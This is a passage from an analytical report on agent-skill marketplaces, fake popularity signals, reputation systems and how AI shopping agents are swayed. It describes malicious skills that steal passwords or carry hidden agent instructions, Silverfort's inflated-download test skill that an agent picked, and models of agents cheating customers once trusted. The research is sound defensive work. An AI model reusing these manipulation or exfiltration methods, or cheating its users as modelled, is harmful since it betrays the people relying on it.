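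These two rates cannot describe the full sample, because an overall rate has to lie between the rates of its two parts, and 26.1% is below both. The comparison must therefore come from a riskier subset. It may be the set of 1,218 skills in which Liu and colleagues deliberately included many with executable scripts. They flagged 38.7% of that set, which fits the star-group rates if about two thirds of its skills came from popular repositories. The subset could also be the 3,574 skills with scripts, of which they flagged 40.6%, if about half came from popular repositories.

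In either case, the 11-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but something other than scrutiny may explain it. For example, Liu and colleagues flagged long skills much more often than short ones, and popular repositories may contain shorter skills. A repository may also have earned its stars for other software before anyone added a skill to it. Even taken at face value, the gap is a weak guide for users. If someone picks one skill from each group at random, the one from the popular repository is safer about 55% of the time, counting ties as half.

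*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, covers 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. On skills.sh, at least one scanner flagged 16.2% of skills with more than 1,000 installs, compared with 19.3% of the others. By contrast, at least one scanner flagged 21.4% of skills from repositories with more than 1,000 stars, compared with 19.0% of the others. Both differences are small, and the installs comparison includes only 755 popular skills.

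Holzbauer and colleagues also found that 61% of repositories with highly installed skills contained at least one flagged skill, compared with 46% of all repositories. This does not show that popular repositories are more dangerous, because a repository with more skills has more chances to contain a flagged one. If each skill independently has a 19% chance of being flagged, a repository with five skills has a 65% chance of containing at least one flagged skill.

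In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk scanned every skill ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February 2026 and the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. They found critical problems in 13.4% of the ClawHub skills and in none of the skills.sh top 100.

| Registry | What counts as a failure | Popular skills | Comparison group |
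|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Conditional verdict | 20% to 35% in each group of 100 | None outside the top 2,500 |
| skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Any of 14 risky patterns | 35.2% (over 100 stars) | 46.1% (the rest) |
| skills.sh, by installs | A flag from at least one scanner | 16.2% (over 1,000 installs) | 19.3% (the rest) |
| skills.sh, by stars | A flag from at least one scanner | 21.4% (over 1,000 stars) | 19.0% (the rest) |
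| skills.sh and ClawHub | A critical problem | 0% (skills.sh top 100) | 13.4% (all of ClawHub) |

### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of "unsafe". The problems Snyk rates as critical are hidden instructions, malicious code and suspicious downloads. Nearly half of the skills that Liu and colleagues flagged had only bad practices, such as not specifying which version of outside software to use. Only 5.2% of all the skills they studied had patterns they considered likely to be malicious.

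The skills.sh top 100 seemed free of malware, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found milder problems there too. Of these skills, 9% brought in outside content that could contain hidden instructions for the agent, and 5% handled passwords or keys carelessly.

Scanners also disagree about the same skill. When Guo and colleagues had eight AI models assess the 20 most downloaded skills, the strictest model gave nine skills a conditional verdict and the most lenient gave one. The rate therefore ranged from 5% to 45% depending on the model, a much larger difference than popularity made. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

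Most of these flags probably do not indicate malice. Holzbauer and colleagues examined 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged the same skill, checking whether the skill made sense as part of its GitHub project. Only 15 cases, or 0.5%, still looked suspicious. Two researchers also inspected 18 of the projects by hand and judged them all benign. This check could miss an attacker who builds a convincing project around a malicious skill, and a benign project can still contain an accidental weakness.

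The most serious flags are more reliable. Liu and colleagues ran 25 of their clearest cases on isolated systems and confirmed malicious behaviour in 18. Three were false alarms, all security tools that read passwords for legitimate reasons.

Scanner errors can also hide a real link between popularity and safety. On a test set, Liu and colleagues' scanner caught 82.5% of vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the rest. Suppose a scanner with those error rates checks for malware, and 1% of popular skills and 2% of unpopular ones contain it. The scanner would flag 6.6% of the popular skills and 7.3% of the unpopular ones. With 1,250 skills in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The flat pattern in Guo and colleagues' data is therefore weak evidence that popularity and malware are unrelated.

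Snyk's comparison has a different problem, because it compares popular skills on skills.sh with all skills on ClawHub. ClawHub's skills may be riskier regardless of popularity. Holzbauer and colleagues ran the same two tools on both registries, and each tool flagged a larger share of skills on ClawHub (17% against 14% with one, 39% against 27% with the other). Snyk's researchers also used the skills.sh top 100 as examples of legitimate skills when they measured false alarms, so their result of zero is not an independent test of those skills. They acknowledge that they did not scan the rest of skills.sh, which makes the registries hard to compare.

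#### The effect of removing bad listings

A scan of current listings misses skills that moderators have already removed. Suppose a registry has 1,000 popular and 1,000 unpopular skills, with 100 unsafe ones in each group. Researchers examine popular skills more closely, so moderators remove 80 of the unsafe popular skills but only 20 of the unsafe unpopular ones. A later scan would find about 2% of popular skills and 8% of unpopular skills unsafe. Popular skills would look about four times as safe, even though both groups started with the same risk and more people had installed the popular ones.

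Liu and colleagues found that 17.3% of the listings they collected led to deleted repositories, and they suspect these included a disproportionate number of malicious skills. If a fifth of the deleted skills had likely malicious patterns, the overall rate would rise from 5.2% to about 8%. Snyk's figure for ClawHub, by contrast, includes skills that had disappeared. Its researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, and only eight of them were still available when Snyk published its findings.

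A single publisher can also greatly change the overall rate. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) covers the first 3,016 ClawHub skills that the malware-scanning service analyzed. The service traced 314 malicious skills to one publisher. If all 314 were among the 534 skills in which Snyk found critical problems, removing that publisher would have reduced ClawHub's critical rate from 13.4% to 6.0%.

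Allowing for these differences, popular skills seem to trigger scanners about as often as other skills, or perhaps slightly less often. It is still unclear whether they are less likely to contain malware.

Even less is known about custom GPTs and about tool servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside tools and data. Liu and colleagues cite *GPTracker*, a 2025 survey by Xinyue Shen and co-authors that identified 2,051 misused GPTs out of 755,297. They also cite a study by Mohammed Mehedi Hasan and co-authors in which 7.2% of tool servers were vulnerable. Guo and colleagues cite a larger study of 10,240 tool servers, about 13% of which contained undocumented high-risk functions. These totals cannot show whether popular GPTs and servers are safer, because they don't separate popular ones from unpopular ones.

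### False popularity on ClawHub

Download counts can also be faked if a marketplace has weak checks. O'Reilly told The Stack that his false downloads in January 2026 had worked because ClawHub did not check whether the same person was downloading a skill repeatedly. He added that ClawHub's interface encouraged users to sort by popularity.

By March, ClawHub had limits on repeated downloads, but researchers at the security company Silverfort found a flaw that let them raise a skill's download count as high as they liked. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes their test skill, which offered to manage email and calendars but also sent the user's name and network address to the company. The skill reached first place in its category. Over six days, it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. When the researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to find a suitable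 skill, it also chose theirs. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and ClawHub's developers fixed it within 24 hours.

The 3,900 runs may have come from fewer than 3,900 users, because an agent can run the same skill many times. Neither experiment included a similar skill without false downloads, so the experiments cannot show how many users the false count attracted. But both skills were new and their publishers had no established following on the site, so most of the interest probably came from the skills' position in the ranking.

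Harmful skills have also reached users. Liu and colleagues describe a cloud backup skill with 2,847 downloads that secretly collected passwords and keys. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that many malicious skills had substantial download counts before they were removed. Some of those downloads may have been fake, so the counts do not show how many people the skills harmed.

#### What scanning adds

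In February, VirusTotal urged registries to scan skills when developers publish them. One reason was a skill called "Yahoo Finance", which contained almost no code and passed every antivirus check. Its setup instructions included installing a separate program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. VirusTotal detected the danger by having an AI model read the instructions.

ClawHub now scans its skills with both VirusTotal and its own AI scanner. In Holzbauer and colleagues' data, VirusTotal flagged 36% of the skills it had scanned and ClawHub's scanner flagged 42%. Warnings on that many listings are hard to use. If 2% of skills were malicious and VirusTotal caught all of them, about 17 in 18 of its warnings would still be on skills that weren't malicious. Silverfort's skill went undetected because the company's researchers had disguised its data collection as ordinary usage reporting.

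The three audits on skills.sh are less strict, with failure rates of 14%, 8% and 4%. Because scanners rarely agree, Vercel's rule of excluding only skills that fail every audit probably removes very few. A rule that excluded any skill that failed even one audit would remove many harmless ones. A more practical compromise would be to hold back skills with critical findings until a person has reviewed them, as Snyk's researchers recommend.

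Better scanners would not fix a weakness in how some marketplaces distribute skills. Skills.sh and another marketplace, SkillsDirectory, link to code on GitHub instead of storing a copy. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills whose GitHub owners had abandoned their account names. Anyone who claimed one of those names could have replaced the code and inherited the skill's install count. The typical affected skill on skills.sh had 25 downloads, but one had 2,032. The researchers reserved the names to protect users and recommended that the marketplaces distribute skills directly.

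### Fake reviewers on ERC-8004

Ratings on the ERC-8004 agent registries are even easier to fake than ClawHub's downloads were. Xiong and colleagues checked how much of the feedback on the registries' three blockchains came from Sybil reviewers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
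| Typical cost of lifting an agent's score past 90 out of 100 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share that keep any rating without the flagged reviewers | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |

To find Sybil reviewers, the researchers grouped accounts that had first received money from the same source. This does not prove that one person controls a group, since strangers may have received their first coins from the same exchange. But the reviewers' behaviour makes coordination more plausible. In the largest groups, accounts worked through long lists of agents and gave them the same scores and labels. On Base, a single account rated one agent 1,181 times.

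Without the flagged reviewers, only about 6,000 of the 34,461 rated agents keep any feedback. Those agents make up 3.5% of all agents registered on the three chains. Some of the remaining feedback may also be dishonest, because the method can miss an attacker who funds each account separately.

Changing a score is cheap because most agents have few ratings and reviewers pay only a small transaction fee. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and the maximum rating is 100. The number of perfect ratings needed to raise its average to a target T is

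n(T − m) / (100 − T)

The typical agent in the data needed only one perfect rating to reach an average of 90, whereas an agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten. On Base, the typical agent had received 70 cents in payments, about 259 times the cost of that one rating.

Reviewers also do not have to show that they have used the agent they review. At least 98.7% of the records on each chain included no evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that agents there commonly accept.

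The fake reviews did not always raise agents' scores. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged reviews raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether these changes affected buyers' choices, or whether highly rated agents were safe to use.

The study found no significant correlation between the scores that the same agents received on different chains. This resembles the comparison of the same vacuum cleaner's ratings on two websites. If the scores measured an agent's quality, they should agree at least roughly. But the mismatch is not evidence that early luck decided the scores, because one chain's reviewers may rate response times while another's rate trustworthiness, and fake reviews add noise.

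### Reputation from payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes making fake reputation more expensive by ignoring reviews and looking at whom other customers pay. The researchers work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used for most of these payments.

Anduin counts another customer's payments only if that customer also pays a seller that the buyer already uses. Counting all payments would not be enough, because a fraudulent seller can create fake customers and pay itself, losing only the transaction fees.

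Suppose a buyer has paid a weather service $4 and is considering a translation service. Customer 1 has paid each service $8, and customer 2 has paid each $1. In one version of Anduin, each customer adds the smallest of three amounts to the translation service's rating: what the buyer paid the weather service, what the customer paid the weather service, and what the customer paid the translation service. Customer 1 adds $4 and customer 2 adds $1, so the rating is 5. The version that did best in tests lets the customers share their limits, which raises the rating to 8.

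A fraudulent translation service could still create fake customers, but they would have to pay the weather service real money, which it would keep. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fraudster who spends m dollars this way cannot get a rating above m, however many fake customers it creates. The proof assumes that the fraudster does not control any seller the buyer already uses.

They tested Anduin on records of agents' payments, with a median payment of one cent. They used 90 days of payments to try to predict which new seller each of 813 buyers would pay next. The best version of Anduin ranked the right seller first for 22.8% of buyers, while ranking sellers by total customers did so for only 3.7%. Counting only customers who shared a seller with the buyer worked about as well as Anduin, at 23.2%, but was much easier to manipulate. A fraudster could reach first place for all 813 buyers by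 spending $358 with that method, compared with $8,259 with Anduin.

That is a substantial improvement, but some attacks remain cheap. Reaching the top 25 for all 813 buyers would cost $554, or about 68 cents per buyer. Reaching first place for the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, would cost $291. A fraudster who expected to take more than $291 from this buyer could still profit.

The test also covers a small and unusual group. Of the 136,646 buyers in the data, only 813 went on to pay an established seller that was new to them within the next 30 days. Anduin cannot recommend anything to a buyer with no payment history, and it cannot rate a new seller until a customer who shares another seller with the buyer has paid it.

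The test measures whether Anduin predicts what buyers choose, not whether they choose well. If buyers had followed an early leader by mistake, a system that favored the same leader would still score well. Anduin also counts payments from real customers as evidence of real service, so it can expose fake customers but not a hidden safety problem.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits buyers' losses instead of ranking sellers. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. If honest agents have extended $20 of trust to a fraudster's accounts, they can have at most $20 of payments at risk there, even if the fraudster adds thousands of fake accounts. A good review makes the trust available again, and a bad review uses it up.

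Approving a payment this way costs about 4 to 21 cents. That may be reasonable for a $50 task, but it is several times the typical payment in the Anduin data. The limit also covers only the money buyers pay, not the value of any documents the seller secretly copies.

### Whether early leads last

None of this evidence shows lock-in. Each skill scan describes a registry at one time, so it cannot show whether the leading skills also led at the start, or whether their early popularity caused their lead. The ClawHub experiments show that a false lead can quickly bring in real users, which is how cumulative advantage begins. But Silverfort's results cover only six days, and O'Reilly stopped his experiment early. It is unclear whether either skill would have kept its position if ClawHub had deleted the false downloads.

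Scores on ERC-8004 may be too easy to change for early ratings to fix the ranking, since anyone can overturn an early lead for a few cents. Honest early ratings therefore do not secure a good agent's position, although a dishonest seller could stay ahead by repeatedly buying new ratings.

Payment-based rankings could prolong early leads, because recommendations bring a seller more paying customers. Anduin's 90-day window would not prevent this if a high position kept attracting buyers. Ramji and colleagues did not test this effect, because they used past payments that their rankings could not have influenced.

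These markets also change so quickly that any snapshot is soon out of date. Snyk found that ClawHub had hosted about 4,000 skills by early February 2026, and five weeks later it listed about 18,400. Zhang and colleagues reported more than 550,000 agent identities registered on blockchains by October, compared with about 173,000 on the three chains that Xiong and colleagues studied in May.

That growth would make a useful test of lock-in. Researchers could take the skills that led ClawHub in February and compare their new installs per week later in the year with those of newer skills for the same task. Total installs would not be enough, because they include the early installs that created the lead. The researchers would also need to test separately how well each skill works, since a February leader might still lead because it is the best.

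Corrected download counts could provide even better evidence. If a registry deletes 4,000 false downloads from a skill's count, researchers could compare the skill's weekly installs after the correction with those of similar skills that never had a false lead. If the skill kept attracting more users than the others, that would show that even a fake start can have lasting effects. If its installs fell back to their level within a few weeks, the effect would have depended mainly on the displayed count and position.

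To connect popularity with safety over time, researchers would need to scan every version of every skill with the same tools. They would also need to record why each removed skill was taken down and how many installs it had by then. Without these records, a later snapshot would look the same whether a registry removed a malicious skill after two days and 50 installs or after two months and 5,000 installs.

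## When the buyers are AI agents

Silverfort's researchers inflated one skill's download count, then asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill, and the agent picked that skill. A single choice is weak evidence, but larger experiments have tested how AI agents respond to ratings, counts and positions when they shop for someone.

### What sways an AI buyer

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked three AI models to choose a good product for a typical person. Each page showed eight Amazon products in two rows of four. They made 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines. They shuffled the products and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges to measure each feature's effect separately.

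The table follows from their estimates. The first two rows assume eight identical products, and the next three assume a product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the product in the best position | 27% | 37% | 20% |
| Chance of choosing the product in the worst position | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| 10% product, rating raised by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
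| 10% product, twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| 10% product, "Overall Pick" badge added | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Exponent on the number of reviews | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the left column, Claude the two middle columns and Gemini the two on the right. Position still mattered when the models received a plain ranked list of product data, which is closer to what an agent gets from searching a skill registry. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Adding an instruction to put price first weakened the effect of the badge, so users can change some of an agent's preferences but not all.

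These models date from 2025 and ran without step-by-step reasoning, so current ones may behave differently. Even within the study, newer models were not always better. When one of eight otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it 64% of the time and Sonnet 4 less than 1% of the time. But when one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, Sonnet 3.7 failed to choose it 7% of the time and Sonnet 4 failed 29% of the time.

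More recent work has found that pictures matter too. The web page for *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an image-editing model repeatedly suggested plausible changes to pictures. The best edits consistently shifted the choices of AI models, and they also shifted people's choices.

### From one choice to a lasting lead

The last row of the table gives a rare measurement of feedback strength. In Allouah and colleagues' statistical model, a product's odds rise with its number of reviews raised to a power, just as the urn formula raises past sales to the power γ. All three exponents are below 1, so a lead based only on extra reviews would eventually fade. The exponents may not hold for very large differences in review counts, because the experiment made only moderate changes.

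Sorting by popularity could make the lead last. Suppose a shop puts the product with more reviews in the top row and its competitor directly below, and reviews grow in proportion to sales. By these estimates, the top row multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by 3.4 when Claude is the buyer, 2.8 with GPT-4.1 and 1.4 with Gemini. The competitor could then stay behind despite a better rating. To be sure of overtaking, it would need a rating at least 0.25 stars higher with Claude, 0.13 with GPT-4.1 or 0.06 with Gemini.

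An unlucky first review could also reduce sales more when the buyers are AI agents. Park and colleagues found that products whose first review was negative had ratings 0.29 stars lower a year later. If Allouah and colleagues' estimates hold for a gap that large, it would cut an average product's share on a page of eight from 12.5% to about 3% with Claude or Gemini and about 1% with GPT-4.1. They did not give people the same pages, so we can't tell from their study whether human shoppers would react less strongly.

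### Many copies of one buyer

People have different tastes, so a small change in a product's popularity sways only some of them. Copies of one AI model differ much less, so the same change could sway nearly all of them at once.

In the urn formula, less variation in buyers' choices raises the feedback strength, γ. Suppose γ is 0.5 for human buyers, so early leads fade. If AI buyers weigh everything in the same way but their choices vary only a third as much, γ triples to 1.5, and one product ends up with the whole market. The AI buyers would also respond more sharply to quality, so a 5% advantage in fitness would count as 16%. Even so, the worse product would usually win permanently if its lead in sales was clearly larger than 34%.

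The measured exponents are lower than that, even though the buyers they describe all use the same model and instructions. But they average over thousands of shuffled pages and eight kinds of product, and the statistical model treats unexplained choices as random. The exponents may therefore understate how closely agents agree when they all see the same page at the same moment.

Allouah and colleagues also ran 1,000 trials per category in which only the products' positions changed. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini each chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands got no sales. In a real shop, those staplers would get no new reviews either, just as options that nobody chooses in the bandit models produce no new data.

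When buyers share a model, an update to it can also end a product's lead suddenly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, sales in the mock shop shifted substantially between products, although the products had not changed, and the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. A market whose buyers used several different models would be less exposed to such shifts and less likely to favour a single product.

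Sellers can exploit a model's preferences too. An AI model rewrote one product's description in each category, with instructions not to invent features. This raised the product's share by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer, and by 24 points at most. Newcomers and publishers of malicious skills could use this method to overtake an early leader without improving their products.

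### How widely agents shop around

An agent could avoid following the crowd by gathering its own information. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Microsoft in a simulated market where some AI agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay for one. It had to find everything the customer wanted, including amenities such as parking or live music, at the lowest price.

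When they started with the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, partly by asking businesses for details such as prices and amenities. This is good evidence that AI buyers can seek information beyond what's in a listing.

AI buyers did worse when they had more choice. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the buyers' total benefit, measured as value minus price, fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses. Gemini contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

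Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and they hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. That description is too strong if the offers were equally good, because the customer then loses nothing by taking the first one. But the preference for first offers could help explain the poor results with long lists, where a bad match may reply first.

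Sellers compete anew to reply first to each customer, so an advantage for fast replies differs from an advantage for early popularity. The speed advantage could accumulate if successful sellers spent their income on faster servers. It could also work against popular sellers if heavy demand slowed their replies.

In another test, some businesses falsely claimed in their descriptions to have 50,000 satisfied customers and the top rating in the city. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored such claims, but two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid these businesses more often. Stronger models may therefore give little weight to what sellers write about themselves while still relying on the numbers and badges that the shop displays. O'Reilly and Silverfort falsified the displayed numbers, so disregarding sellers' claims would not have stopped them.

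Neither experiment gave the agents a security audit to read. The agents' strong response to the "Overall Pick" badge suggests they might also follow an audit badge, regardless of the audit's quality.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that much depends on who controls the agent. An agent that worked only for its user could watch marketplaces for unfair practices and switch to better ones, while one controlled by a platform could favour the platform's own products. Users would also find it hard to leave a platform whose agent had spent years learning their habits.

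This argument is plausible, but the evidence so far shows how agents respond to what they see on a page, not whether they would monitor marketplaces or test products over time. Neither experiment measured lock-in. Bansal and colleagues point out that their agents had no earlier purchases to learn from, and in the mock shop one agent's purchase did not change what the next agent saw.

### What a rating of an agent refers to

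Agents can also be the products in a marketplace, which makes it less clear what a rating describes. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation cannot work for AI agents as it does for people. Ratings help when past behaviour predicts future behaviour, when a bad record hurts the person who earned it, and when that person cannot easily start again under a new name. But an AI agent combines a model, instructions, tools and stored memory, and its operator can replace any of these while the name and ratings stay the same.

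They describe three ways an operator can exploit this. The operator can build a good record with one system and then substitute another. ERC-8004, for example, ties an agent's identity to a blockchain address, which does not change when the operator installs a different model. The operator can also drop a bad record by registering again, or copy a trusted agent's behaviour and modify the copy.

Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents, and that marketplaces should monitor and restrict them instead. They are right that a name alone guarantees little, but their conclusion is too strong. One of their reasons is that a model cannot learn from punishment, because its parameters stay fixed while it is in use. But if the rest of the agent also stays fixed, its past behaviour should be a better guide to its future behaviour.

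Punishment can also work through the operator, who loses income when an agent's rating falls. Hu and colleagues accept that today's commercial services have identifiable operators, but they expect more agents to act through long chains of delegation or with no responsible owner. If that happens, their objection will be stronger.

Weak identity can make early ratings matter more or less. If an operator quietly switches an agent to a cheaper model, the old ratings keep the agent near the top even though users were rating a different model. If an agent with bad early ratings registers again, those ratings no longer lower its rank.

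Easy re-registration can also protect established agents, because it makes newcomers look suspicious. Suppose 20 honest agents and 5 dishonest ones enter a market. If each registers once, a new listing has an 80% chance of belonging to an honest agent. If each dishonest agent registers ten times, the chance falls to 29%, and buyers have good reason to stay with agents they know. Hu and colleagues cite Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's 2001 result that, when new names are free, no arrangement works better than making newcomers earn trust first.

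### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, use a mathematical model to ask when reputation is enough to keep an agent honest. A better rating and a longer record bring an agent more business. In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee or steal part of the money it is handling. If it steals, it loses some or all of its reputation and may pay to start again under a new name.

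Let θ be the share of the money that the agent can steal, f its fee as a share of the same money, and β the weight it gives to each period compared with the one before. If ratings change very slowly and the agent has to start again after stealing, a better reputation makes stealing more tempting when

θ > f / (1 − β)

The right-hand side is the total value of current and future fees for each dollar of business per period. A better reputation increases both the amount the agent can steal and the fees it would lose, and the condition shows which grows faster.

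In their main numerical example, Gatta and colleagues set θ at 70% and f at 6%. The table gives dollar amounts for this example in the limiting case where an honest agent's business stays constant. It assumes that the busiest agent handles $10,000 per period, starting again costs $500, and a new identity attracts $100 of business per period.

| Business per period | β | Deposit | Total value of honesty | Total value of stealing once, then honesty |
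|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.9 | None | $1,200 | $954 |
| $10,000 | 0.9 | None | $6,000 | $6,554 |
| $10,000 | 0.9 | 10% of business | $5,700 | $5,551 |
| $10,000 | 0.95 | None | $12,000 | $6,614 |

When β is 0.9 and there is no deposit, the small agent does better by staying honest and the large one does better by stealing. Stealing becomes the better choice at about $4,460 of business per period. Buyers who always chose the agent with the best record would therefore choose one with a reason to cheat them.

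A deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals removes the temptation here, even though tying up the money costs an honest agent 3% of the deposit each period. Gatta and colleagues also prove that, under some additional assumptions, larger deposits never increase the effort honest agents put into quality and may reduce it.

Giving more weight to the future also keeps the large agent honest. An operator who expects a new model to make its agent obsolete within months would probably give the future less weight, so rapid progress in AI could make reputation a weaker incentive for honesty.

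Gatta and colleagues find that stealing is generally less attractive to an agent when it must then start again under a new name than when it can keep its old name and part of its record. A marketplace that deletes a dishonest agent's whole record therefore deters theft better than one that only adds a bad review.

The model's customers do not anticipate that a highly rated agent may be about to cheat, so the model may overstate how much business such an agent would get. The model also assumes that stealing damages the agent's reputation. An agent that secretly copied its customers' files could keep its rating, so it would not have to choose between stealing and continuing to earn fees.

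### Tying records to versions and tasks

In Gatta and colleagues' model, an agent's new score is (1 − λ) times the old one plus λ times the latest feedback, so a larger λ gives old ratings less weight. Suppose an agent has a score of 0.95 and its operator installs a worse system that earns feedback of 0.50 each time. After ten updates, the score is still 0.91 if λ is 0.01, but only 0.66 if λ is 0.1. A larger λ therefore exposes the change sooner, and it erases an early lead faster. But it also lets a dishonest agent recover its score faster and makes an honest agent's long record less valuable.

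A more direct solution is configuration binding, Hu and colleagues' term for using cryptography to link an agent's identity to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. It is hard to decide which changes should count. An agent's memory may change with every task, so a rule that counted every change would constantly reset its reputation, but a rule that ignored small changes could miss a one-line edit to the agent's instructions that makes it dangerous.

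An agent's record can also mislead a customer who needs a different kind of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of task and giving more weight to results that have been checked thoroughly. In its example, an established agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only 10 security audits, which automated scanners checked. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of the audits successful. A customer who needs an audit of a contract that controls $10 million should choose the newer agent, although a single overall score would probably favour the established one.

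Chishti and colleagues have not tested the system, but the example shows how an early lead in one kind of work might not carry over to another.
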